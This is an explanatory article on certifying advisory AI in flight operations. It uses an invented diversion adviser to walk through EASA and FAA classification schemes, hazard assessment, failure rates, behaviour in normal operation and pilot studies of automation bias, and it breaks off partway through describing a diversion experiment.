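# Advisory AI in flight operations: normal behaviour, failure handling and the tracing of requirements to evidence

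## What is an advisory AI in flight operations, and which rules apply to it?

An advisory AI in flight operations is an AI-based system that gives pilots information or recommendations but leaves the decisions and the flying to them. It might forecast how long a storm will stay over an airport, or list the airports that an aircraft with a hydraulic fault can still use. The pilots weigh the output against whatever else they know and decide whether to follow it.

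Airliners were already heavily automated before machine learning. An autopilot can hold a heading, for example, and a flight management computer predicts fuel and arrival times. Engineers wrote the rules these systems follow, and an inspector can trace each rule to the reason for it. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out what evidence to accept in place of written rules.

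### Informing, recommending and acting

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document on machine learning. It uses a model from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who in 2000 divided a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing among options, and carrying out the choice. A system that informs does some of the acquiring and analysing, for instance by reporting that the runway at Airport B is wet and 3,000 metres long. A system that recommends also supports the choice, for instance by putting Airport B at the top of a list. A system that acts carries out the choice by entering the new route or turning the aircraft. An advisory AI may inform and recommend, but may not act.

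Informing and recommending overlap. A system that lists airports by distance is giving information, but if it orders them by overall suitability, it is making a recommendation, whether or not the screen labels it as one. A busy crew might well treat the top airport on either list as advice.

### The diversion adviser

A flight diverts when it cannot land at its planned destination, perhaps because of weather, a closed runway or a fault on board. The crew then have to choose another airport while they deal with the original problem.

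*Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, by Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, describes a research system from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The researchers interviewed pilots and analysed videos of emergencies in simulator sessions. Pilots most wanted help making decisions in abnormal, high-workload situations. The sudden need to choose an alternate airport stood out, so the researchers built their early design around it. They want the system to give the crew better information, improve their analysis of the situation and improve their range of options. For the AI core, they discuss a learning classifier system, which learns if-then rules that a person can read, as one of the most suitable candidates. This is a concept paper, and although the interviews can show that pilots want such help, they can't show whether pilots choose better airports with it.

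Companies are developing similar products. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition EASA ran in September 2026. Kairós designed it to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

The diversion adviser is an invented system of the same family, with enough detail to reason about:

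- **Users:** the two pilots of an airliner.
- **Task:** choosing an airport when the flight cannot reach its destination.
- **Inputs:** the aircraft's position, fuel on board, current and forecast weather, runway data, and any faults that the aircraft's own systems report.
- **Outputs:** a ranked list of airports, with the figures behind each ranking and a reason for each airport it rules out.
- **Outside its function:** entering a route, contacting air traffic control, or changing the aircraft's path.

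Conventional software inside the adviser gathers the data and calculates fuel and landing distance. A trained model uses those results to score the airports. The developer freezes the model before approval, so it does not learn in service. Issue 02 covers only frozen models.

Suppose a brake fault has raised the landing distance an aircraft needs to 2,300 metres (all numbers here are illustrative). Airport A is 40 nautical miles away, but its runway is only 2,100 metres long. Airport B is 90 nautical miles away with 3,000 metres of wet runway, and the aircraft would land there with 3.1 tonnes of fuel left. Airport C is 210 nautical miles away with 3,600 metres of dry runway, and the aircraft would land there with 2.4 tonnes left. The adviser rules out A because the runway is too short, and ranks B above C. The captain may still prefer C, because the airline has mechanics there or because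 they distrust the rain at B, and the system has to allow that choice.

### EASA's levels and the FAA's categories

Issue 02 sorts AI-based systems by what they do and by how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

Level 1A, human augmentation, covers support for acquiring and analysing information, which can include prediction. Level 1B, human assistance, covers support for a decision, in which the user chooses between two or more courses of action, such as accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency. A system may show only some of the alternatives and still count as 1B.

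At Level 2 the system itself can carry out actions. In Level 2A (cooperation), it follows a division of tasks that the designers set in advance, and the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. One of EASA's examples is a system that decides at the last moment of an approach whether to continue the landing, and the pilot can override it. In Level 2B (collaboration), the user and the system share a goal and can reassign tasks between them during the flight, so the user has only partial authority. EASA's example is a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the system has authority to decide and act with limited human oversight (3A) or none (3B). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for automation that processes information without interacting directly with a user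 or having any link to a decision.

The diversion adviser is Level 1B. Its weather and runway pages would be 1A on their own, but EASA gives the whole system the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches. The level is also static, so the adviser stays 1B even if a fault leaves it able to show only unranked data.

The adviser's level could change if it loaded the route by itself after the crew selected Airport B. Issue 02 places automatic execution in Level 2A even where the user made the decision. The document is not entirely consistent on this point, because a note elsewhere allows some automatic action at Level 1, depending on how the operator will use the system. Its guidance to applicants is to assume the higher level when in doubt, so a developer who wants to stay at Level 1B would do best to leave route entry to the pilots.

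The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), starts from the task. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) holds that designers automate particular tasks and not "the aircraft", and it separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, such as a fuel calculation on a flight-deck display. It then proposes four categories:

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot perform a task but cannot perform it alone.
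- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and stands ready to take over.
- **Alternative** automation performs the task without supervision while it is running, though perhaps not in all conditions; outside them the pilot does the work.
- **Autonomous** automation performs the task unsupervised, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

The diversion adviser is information automation, and for the task of choosing an airport it is assistive. The table compares it with variants that do less or more. Neither regulator has published a pairing of the two schemes for a system like this, so the pairing here is an interpretation.

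| What the system does | EASA level | FAA category |
|---|---|---|
| Shows weather, runway and fuel figures for nearby airports | 1A | Assistive |
| Also ranks the airports (the diversion adviser) | 1B | Assistive |
| Also loads the route once the crew have chosen | 2A | Supervised, for route entry |
| Chooses and flies the diversion, trading tasks with the crew as it goes | 2B | Supervised |
| Chooses and flies the diversion; a person overrides it only after an alert | 3A | Alternative |
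| Chooses and flies the diversion with no means for anyone to take over | 3B | Autonomous |

The two schemes differ on how finely to divide a system's work before classifying it. EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into low-level functions, because that can push the level too high. The FAA says it may be necessary to break a large task into smaller ones. If the adviser's fuel calculation is classified by itself, it is no longer "assistive", because the software performs the whole task. It is "supervised" if the crew must monitor the calculation, and "alternative" if they may rely on the figure without monitoring it. An applicant in both jurisdictions could therefore end up with one EASA level and several FAA categories for the same system.

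Neither scheme measures how dangerous a system is, and one that only makes recommendations can still lead a crew to a runway that is too short. EASA handles criticality separately, through assurance levels, and the FAA lists it among the factors it considers alongside the category. EASA also regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, so a crew using a diversion adviser is as accountable for the diversion as it would be without one.

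### The dispute over "teaming"

EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA objects to the words "teaming" and "assistant". Its framework states, "Automation is a tool, not a person," and the FAA argues that personifying a system can give pilots a wrong mental model of what it can do. For example, a pilot who thinks of the diversion adviser as a colleague might assume that it has noticed smoke in the cabin, even though smoke is not among its inputs.

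That worry is plausible, though the framework cites no experiment showing that the vocabulary alone has this effect. EASA's terms also make a technical distinction that designers need to express, since "cooperation" means a fixed pattern of tasks and "collaboration" means one that changes in flight. But Issue 02 partly supports the FAA's side. It concedes that AI-based systems have no situation awareness, only a "situation representation", and says it writes "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. EASA could probably replace the word "teaming" and keep most of what it needs from the term.

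The agencies have worked together despite this disagreement. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its first proposed AI rules, along with Boeing, Thales and others. The disagreement matters little for the diversion adviser, since EASA does not apply the teaming label to Level 1. The word "adviser" is open to the same complaint, though, and it is safer to think of the system as a calculation with a display than as a third person in the cockpit.

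### The engineers' vocabulary

A requirement is a checkable statement of something the system must do, such as "The adviser shall not recommend a runway shorter than the required landing distance." Verification means checking that the finished system meets its requirements, while validation means checking that the requirements themselves are correct and complete. A system can pass every test of the runway requirement and still be unsafe if nobody wrote a requirement about crosswind. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean checking a model during development on data held back from training.) A failure condition is an effect of a failure or error on the aircraft or the people in it, and engineers classify it by severity.

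Three industry documents guide this work. ARP4754B describes how to develop aircraft and their systems, from the functions they must perform down to requirements for each part. ARP4761A describes the safety assessment methods engineers use to identify failure conditions and trace their causes. DO-178C sets out what developers must plan, check and record for airborne software, with stricter requirements where an error would have worse consequences. Regulators recognise these documents as one way to show that a design complies with the rules, but they are not law, and an applicant may propose another way.

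DO-178C assumes that people can trace code back to requirements, but a trained model can't be traced line by line in this way. EASA addresses this with "learning assurance", which is planned evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model. ED-324/ARP6983 is the industry standard meant to cover the same topics.

### What binds and what is only proposed

At the end of 2026, most of the rules that apply to a diversion adviser also apply to any other equipment. Aircraft certification rules require failures with worse effects to be less likely. Operating rules govern how airlines and crews use onboard equipment. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation safety law. The detailed aviation specifications written in response to the Act are still in draft.

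Issue 02 is guidance and is not generally binding, but EASA may invoke it in a particular certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will settle an unusual point. Developers assign software an assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. Issue 02 says EASA will initially accept components trained by supervised learning (on labelled examples) only if they contain nothing at level A or B. If the safety assessment put the adviser's trained model at level B, the developer would have to redesign the system so that less depended on the model.

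The assessment also depends on where the adviser runs. If it is part of the certified aircraft, an established safety assessment process applies. If an airline introduces it under the operating rules, for example on a tablet, Issue 02 contains no initial assessment method. EASA intends to develop one in its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742.

That task produced its first draft rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the draft as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. The draft is generic, but Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would carry the framework into the regulations of each aviation domain, which are the rules aircraft makers and airlines work under. Comments on the first notice closed in March 2026. In September,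 Ryan found that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second notice. Even if EASA publishes the second notice before the year ends, it will only be a draft for comment.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. Issue 02 already covers the main topics for a Level 1B advisory system whose model is trained on labelled examples.

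The FAA has no equivalent draft rule. Its 2025 framework, which it calls an initial step, offers terminology and principles, including a preference for working within existing regulations and changing them only slightly. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* holds that AI must be shown to be safe before aviation uses it, but the agency's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning accepts that traditional design assurance will not be enough to show this. So the agency wants to keep its rules largely intact while changing the evidence used to meet them. Unmanned Airspace reported in 2024 that the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a certification path early. A report in the US national transport library, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*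 (2026), covers research from 2021 to 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. An American developer of a diversion adviser would have to negotiate much of the evidence with the FAA case by case.

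## How dangerous is wrong advice, compared with no advice?

Certification rules require worse failures to be rarer, so a developer has to determine how bad each failure is before designing against it. For the diversion adviser, this mostly means comparing a blank screen with a confident recommendation of the wrong airport. The wrong recommendation is usually worse, and the rules can require it to be thousands of times rarer.

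### From functions to targets

Engineers make this comparison through a functional hazard assessment, which looks at what a system does before anyone has decided how to build it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular describing one acceptable way to meet the US safety rule, sets out the process. The European counterpart is CS 25.1309, which belongs to the same set of equipment rules for large aeroplanes as EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The two agencies use the same severity classes. The work goes roughly as follows:

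1. List the functions. The adviser rules out unsuitable airports, ranks the rest and shows the figures behind the ranking.
2. Ask how each function can fail. It may disappear, or it may carry on and be wrong. The list can be short even for complicated software: the FAA suggests that the failures of a system for predicting windshear come down to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.
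3. Work out the effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board. Bad weather or a long diversion can make the effect worse, and a crew who notice the problem can make it milder.
4. Put the effect in a severity class, which sets the target.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000), with no calculation required |
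| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion), and no single failure may cause it |

A failure with no safety effect has no target. The limits are approximate. For a hazardous condition, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the figure shown.

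The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the resulting allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among them. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe, but doesn't accept the number alone as proof of compliance.

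### How the diversion adviser can fail

The classes in this table are illustrative. A real team would need pilots, and probably simulator sessions, to defend them.

| Failure | Example | Likely effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of advice | The screen shows that no ranking is available | The crew choose an airport from charts, weather reports and their own calculations | Minor, or major if they are already very busy |
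| Misleading advice | An airport with too short a runway appears first | The crew may fly there and run off the end | Hazardous, perhaps catastrophic |
| Late advice | The ranking appears after the aircraft has passed the best airport | The crew decide without it, or turn back and use more fuel | Minor or major |
| Stale advice | The ranking uses an hour-old weather report and does not show its age | Like misleading advice, if the weather has since worsened | Up to hazardous |
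| Advice that keeps changing | Airports B and C swap places every minute | The crew lose time and may disagree about the plan | Major |
| Failed monitor | The function that should flag bad advice has stopped working | Nothing happens until the advice is wrong, and then nobody is told | Major |

The last row follows the FAA circular, which treats the loss of a failure indication as a separate failure condition. The applicant must class it as major unless they can show otherwise. They must also assess failures in which a monitor raises alarms about good advice.

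Misleading advice usually ranks as more dangerous than missing advice, because a crew who know that advice is missing can replace it. Suppose that the message about the brake fault never reaches the adviser (the numbers are again illustrative). The adviser uses the normal landing distance of 1,700 metres and puts Airport A, with its 2,100-metre runway, at the top of the list, although the aircraft needs 2,300 metres. With a blank screen, the crew would have spent several minutes of a busy flight looking up the landing distance for the fault themselves. With Airport A at the top of the list, they may think the problem is already solved and not look it up.

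EASA's guidance on fuel gauges already separates wrong readings from missing ones. It requires the safety analysis to cover at least a gauge that reads too high and a gauge that gives no reading. The direction of the error matters because a gauge that reads too low might cause a needless diversion but would not let the crew run out of fuel without realising it.

Losing the adviser can be more dangerous than getting wrong advice. If the adviser ranks Airport C above Airport B when B is slightly better, the advice is wrong but both airports are safe. Losing the adviser halfway through a difficult diversion could easily be worse. It therefore helps to split misleading advice into two failure conditions: listing an unusable airport as usable, and ranking usable airports in a poor order.

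If loss of advice is classed as minor and misleading advice as hazardous, their probability limits are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷, a factor of 10,000 apart. That gives designers a strong reason to withhold doubtful advice. They can withhold too much, though, because an adviser that gives no advice in most emergencies is not much use.

### An illustrative sum

Engineers can estimate how often misleading advice reaches a crew by multiplying the chance of each step. All the figures below are invented.

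| Step | Assumption | Rate per flight hour after this step |
|---|---|---|
| A diversion arises | 1 in 10,000 flight hours | 10⁻⁴ |
| The advice is wrong | 1% of diversions | 10⁻⁶ |
| The monitor misses it | 10% of wrong advice | 10⁻⁷ |
| The crew miss it too | 10%, if they catch 90% | 10⁻⁸ |
| | 75%, if they catch only 25% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Undetected misleading advice occurs at 10⁻⁷ per hour, exactly the limit for a hazardous condition. Any that the crew catch would add margin. If the condition is catastrophic, the rate is 10 times the limit even after counting what the more alert crew would catch.

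The risk looks low largely because diversions are rare, which has nothing to do with the adviser. Under FAA guidance, a failure condition confined to particular flight operations should meet its target during those operations, without averaging the risk over a whole flight. On a strict reading, the calculation would therefore assume that a diversion is already under way. Misleading advice then gets past the monitor in 1 of every 1,000 diversions, which is 10,000 times the hazardous limit when converted by the FAA's method. The FAA does let applicants use probabilities for some operational events, and it publishes accepted values, such as 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for a go-around (an abandoned landing), but none for diversions. A developer who wants to use the 1 in 10,000 figure for diversions would need good statistics and an early agreement with the regulator.

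Multiplying also assumes that the developer measured each factor in the right circumstances. The 1% has to be the error rate during diversions, which often happen in weather that makes airports hard to assess. The 10% has to be the monitor's miss rate on the errors this model makes. If the model and the monitor read the same outdated weather report, both may be wrong at the same time. A monitor that misses half the errors would raise the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the limit.

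A monitor can also break down without anyone noticing and stay broken for many flights, which engineers call a latent failure. Under CS 25.1309, a developer must eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition or, if that is impractical, shorten the time they can last. One approach the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. In this example, a monitor at that limit would raise the overall miss rate only from 10% to about 10.1%. Errors that a working monitor cannot recognise therefore matter far more here than its breakdowns, and a self-test at power-up would not reveal those errors.

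### How much credit can the crew be given?

The 90% and 25% figures help show how much depends on the crew, but they should not be used in a certification calculation, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error. It treats crew credit more like a yes-or-no question. The applicant must verify that the system gives the crew the indication they need, that they will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If so, the analysis may assume that the crew will act correctly in time. Otherwise the applicant has to change the task or the system.

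Undetected misleading advice does not easily meet the first condition, because nothing indicates that anything is wrong. The crew are protected only by checks they would make anyway. They could catch the error by calculating the landing distance on separate equipment with the brake fault entered by hand, but not by rereading the figures on the adviser's page, which are also wrong because the fault message is missing.

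A developer can also mistakenly count the crew's check twice. Suppose the team classes misleading advice as hazardous rather than catastrophic because the crew will probably notice a short runway. If the team then multiplies the rate of misleading advice by the share of errors the crew miss, it has counted the crew's check once to relax the target and again to meet it.

*Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, describes a method that makes the credit easier to see. Analysts rate the severity of a crew error without any mitigation, identify the mitigations, and rate it again. In the adviser example, the crew's error would be accepting Airport A. Without mitigation, the aircraft overruns the runway, which could be catastrophic. With a mandatory, independent landing-distance check, the crew might only have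 to change plans late, perhaps a major effect. The lower rating depends entirely on the check, so the developer needs strong evidence that crews will carry it out under pressure.

Developers have been wrong before about how crews will respond to failures. FlightGlobal reported that EASA proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crews in functional hazard assessments, after finding that most applicants did no systematic work to validate theirs. The International Federation of Airworthiness quotes EASA as saying that crews in service may not recognise, interpret and respond to failures as designers assumed, and links the concern to the fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* covers the later stage, when manufacturers must analyse reports of human performance problems in service.

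The next section covers experiments on how often pilots follow wrong advice. These can inform the decision about crew credit, but they cannot give a catch rate that applies in every case. The safer policy is to meet the target with no crew credit for undetected misleading advice, and to treat anything the crew catch as extra safety margin.

### Where does a model's error rate belong?

Probability targets suit parts that break at random, such as a power supply, whose average failure rate engineers can estimate from service records. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in the landing-distance program produces the same wrong answer whenever the same case comes up. As EASA explains in Issue 02, safety assessments normally do not quantify the reliability of software. They count failures of the hardware and of the input data, and rely on disciplined development to keep design errors acceptably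 unlikely. The assurance level follows from the severity class. Before any credit for system architecture, a function gets level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.

A trained model doesn't fit this scheme well. The adviser's model is frozen, so it repeats its mistakes as ordinary software does. But its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time even if they did everything properly, and they measure how often.

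Issue 02 makes that measurement part of the safety assessment. The developer defines the model's failure modes, such as ranking an unusable airport first, picks a metric that reflects them, and converts the result into a cautious probability. The developer then adds a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between error on development data and error on new cases. If the model errs in 0.6% of development cases and the gap could reach 0.4 percentage points, the assessment would use 1% (illustrative figures). Finally, the developer works out how later processing changes the failure rate and studies the conditions in which errors are most common.

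That last step matters because these error rates are averages, as EASA cautions. Suppose that 5% of diversions involve mountain airports, and that the model is wrong 10.5% of the time there and 0.5% of the time elsewhere. The average error rate is 1%, but for a crew diverting to a mountain airport, a calculation based on that average gives a result that is too low by a factor of about ten.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The safety assessment accounts for randomness in the data, such as noise in a wind measurement, while learning assurance addresses gaps in what the model has learned, such as those left by a shortage of examples from mountain airports. So the error rate belongs in the safety assessment, but only as an assumption that learning assurance has to justify. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still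 difficult and needs further work.

A second model doesn't necessarily help. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.01% of cases. If half of one model's errors also occur in the other, both will be wrong in 0.5% of cases. EASA therefore advises applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. Two models trained on the same diversions may well fail that check.

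If misleading advice is hazardous and the model's output reaches the screen unchecked, the model would be at level B, which EASA will not at first accept, however low the error rate. Handling unusable airports separately from poorly ordered ones could avoid this. Conventional software, outside the machine-learning part, can compare every runway with the required landing distance and remove those that are too short, whatever score the model gave them. With similar checks for fuel and weather, the model could do little worse than rank usable airports poorly, which the developer may be able to class as major. The more demanding level then applies to the conventional checks and the data they use, including the brake-fault message, and engineers have established methods for those.

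### Hazards between the crew and the system

Even a correct output can create a hazard, depending on what the crew are doing when it arrives. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find such hazards. The analyst draws the work of the person and the machine side by side, each as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them.

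At each of these points, the analyst asks what could go wrong with the machine's output. It might jump when the input changes slightly, fail to convey its uncertainty, or degrade abruptly near the edge of the conditions the machine was designed for. The analyst also asks whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, use it for something else, or ignore it. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

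The worked example is an invented system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The analysis finds that the sequence might change too often, or that a controller might not understand it in time. Controllers who keep receiving advice they can't follow may start to ignore the system, or may accept its advice without understanding it. The example is a demonstration on paper, and Larwood and colleagues did not test whether their method finds more hazards than other methods do.

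Testing the model alone seems to miss some problems with the diversion adviser. Suppose Airports B and C rank almost equally and the wind at B keeps shifting. The adviser updates every 30 seconds, but the crew need four minutes to review an airport and brief the approach (illustrative figures). By the time they finish, the ranking may have changed several times. Each ranking was right for the wind at that moment, so the model would pass a test that compared each one with the correct answer. The crew still lose time and fuel, and one pilot may be preparing for B while the other prepares for C.

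The designer could keep the ranking unchanged until another airport leads by a clear margin. But the ranking could then become outdated, so the system would have to update it immediately on news that B's runway has closed.

The crew might also use the adviser for something it was not designed to do. A captain with a seriously ill passenger might divert to the adviser's top-ranked airport, although the adviser has no data on hospitals. The runway, weather and fuel figures could all be correct while the nearest suitable hospital is hours away by road. A search for broken components would not reveal the problem, but an analyst who asked what the captain was trying to do would probably find it quickly, and might solve it by making the display show which factors the ranking uses.

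## How should the system behave when everything works?

In the shifting-wind example, the adviser ranked the airports correctly at every update but still slowed the crew down. A specification for normal operation therefore has to cover when advice appears, what it is based on and how it changes, as well as whether it is right. The developer also has to decide whether the system should show facts about each airport, recommend one, or point out possible problems throughout the flight. Experiments with pilots suggest that this choice matters most when the system is wrong.

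### What the specification has to fix

All the settings in this table are illustrative.

| Behaviour | Setting for the diversion adviser |
|---|---|
| When advice appears | Facts about nearby airports at any time; a ranking only after a pilot asks for one and enters the reason for diverting |
| Data | Fuel and faults from the aircraft's own systems, runways from the navigation database, weather and closures by datalink |
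| Age of data | Weather reports up to 70 minutes old and radar images up to 15, with the age always on the screen |
| Response time | First ranking within 5 seconds of the request |
| Stability | Another airport takes first place only if it leads by 5 points out of 100 for a full minute, or if the current leader becomes unusable |
| Ranking criteria | Runway, fuel and weather limits first, then flight time, safety margins and the airline's preferences |
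| Silence | No sounds or new windows during take-off, final approach or landing |
| Conflicting sources | A fixed order of precedence for each kind of data |

The adviser needs a limit on the age of its data, and it should count that age from the moment of observation. A weather radar image sent to the cockpit combines readings from several ground stations, so it is already old when it arrives. According to *The Effect of Time Display Format on Cognitive Performance* (2024), pilots tend to overlook this delay or underestimate its effect, and no common standard exists for displaying it. If the adviser counted age from arrival, an image labelled "1 minute" could show where a storm was 15 minutes ago, and a storm moving at 30 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in that time. The limit can also be too strict. Many airports issue routine weather reports only once an hour, so a 20-minute limit would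 leave the adviser without a valid report from them for most of every hour.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a working diversion assistant that runs on a tablet and ranks airports. It scores each airport on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Falling short of a criterion lowers the score more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew want 2 tonnes of fuel left at landing, and the system adds 2 points for each tonne above that and subtracts 20 for each tonne below. Airport B, where the aircraft would land with 3.1 tonnes, gains 2.2 points, while an airport where it would land with 1.5 tonnes loses 10.

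Adding up the scores lets strong ones make up for a failed criterion, so a very close airport could come first even if its runway was 200 metres too short. The conventional checks described earlier prevent this by removing such airports. The adviser still lists them, because a captain with an uncontrollable fire on board might sensibly accept a runway that is too short.

The criteria also depend on the emergency. A 16-knot crosswind may be unremarkable in normal flight but critical after an engine failure, so the tablet assistant changes its highlights when the pilot enters the type of emergency. Of the 32 pilots who tried the assistant, 17 asked what exactly its figures took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach or whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical fault. The developer has to define these figures before anyone can say that a ranking is correct.

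### Waiting for the crew

*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, who worried about having to dismiss unsuitable suggestions or type in information when they were already busy. This problem is known as "clumsy automation", which saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, saw something similar in a simulator at Cranfield University. Four pilots, each flying alone, used an assistant that worked through an engine-shutdown checklist after an oil-temperature warning. It waited 5 to 10 seconds before each step so the pilot could check it. The pilots had helped estimate these timings beforehand, but found them too short in the simulator. They wanted to manage the descent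 and speak to air traffic control first, and suggested a button to start the assistant when they were ready. They also worried that its spoken messages would mask radio calls, and mostly preferred chimes, or speech they could switch off.

That assistant carried out actions, so it went beyond an advisory AI, and four interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. But the complaints about timing still apply to an adviser. After an engine failure, the crew need several minutes to secure the engine before they think about airports, and a ranking that appears during that time distracts them. It is better for the system to wait until the crew ask for one. The exception is when the airport they have chosen closes, because they need to know that immediately.

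When choosing these settings, developers can reasonably start by asking experienced pilots how long a task takes. The Cranfield result is a warning that they also need to test those estimates in a simulator, even with the pilots who gave them.

### When two sources disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

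The two collision-avoidance systems had coordinated their instructions, which would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed them. German investigators found that the rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew therefore had less than a minute, at night, to decide whether to obey the system or the controller, without knowing what the other crew had decided. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, is now explicit that pilots responding to the system will at times manoeuvre against a controller's instructions. The system can track how the aircraft are moving relative to each other many times a second, while the controller's radar display updates at intervals.

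A diversion adviser shouldn't simply copy that rule. Collision avoidance takes precedence because it has fresher data and coordinates both aircraft, and the adviser has neither advantage over a controller who reports that a runway has just closed. The order has to depend on the type of information:

- **Runway closures:** the newest report from air traffic control wins, and the crew can enter it by hand.
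- **Aircraft faults:** if the crew's entry and the aircraft's fault message differ, the adviser uses whichever requires the longer runway.
- **Landing distance:** the airline's approved performance calculation overrides the adviser's figure.
- **Choice of airport:** the captain decides.

Crews usually have minutes to choose an airport, so the adviser can show a disagreement and let them resolve it. The default order still matters if they don't have time. Both pilots need to work from the same data. EASA gives the example of two pilots assessing the weather from different sources, whose values and reliability may differ. If only one pilot's tablet has received the latest weather, the two tablets could rank different airports first even though both calculated correctly.

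### Facts, recommendations and hints

An advisory AI can show the crew a status display or recommend an airport. It can also give continuous hints during normal flight, marking possible problems at nearby airports so that the crew already have a rough plan when something goes wrong.

The main danger with all three is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) distinguishes misuse, which is accepting wrong advice, from disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. Designers can't solve the problem just by making pilots suspicious of the system, because a suspicious crew would reject correct advice more often.

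Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two of these forms in the cockpit. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing the icing condition, and one a command display telling them how to respond. The aid was a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as using the whole aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring how ice changes its performance and control.

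Both displays helped when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid when it was inaccurate. The loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar types of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A pilot in icing has to react quickly, though, while a crew choosing an airport normally has more time to check. The diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a closer match. Thirty-two professional pilots, in four groups of eight, flew a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 one at a time. Every group had a map and a table of airports with runway, weather and fuel data, and the first group had nothing more. The second also received up to three recommended airports in an emergency. The third saw coloured hints in the table,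 during normal flight and in the emergency, but no recommendations. The fourth had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

Each pilot faced three situations. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the system also favoured. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and 31 chose Casablanca, again the system's choice. Pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather stay in Europe, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Nearly all the pilots without AI chose it too, so these two cases provide little evidence about automation bias.

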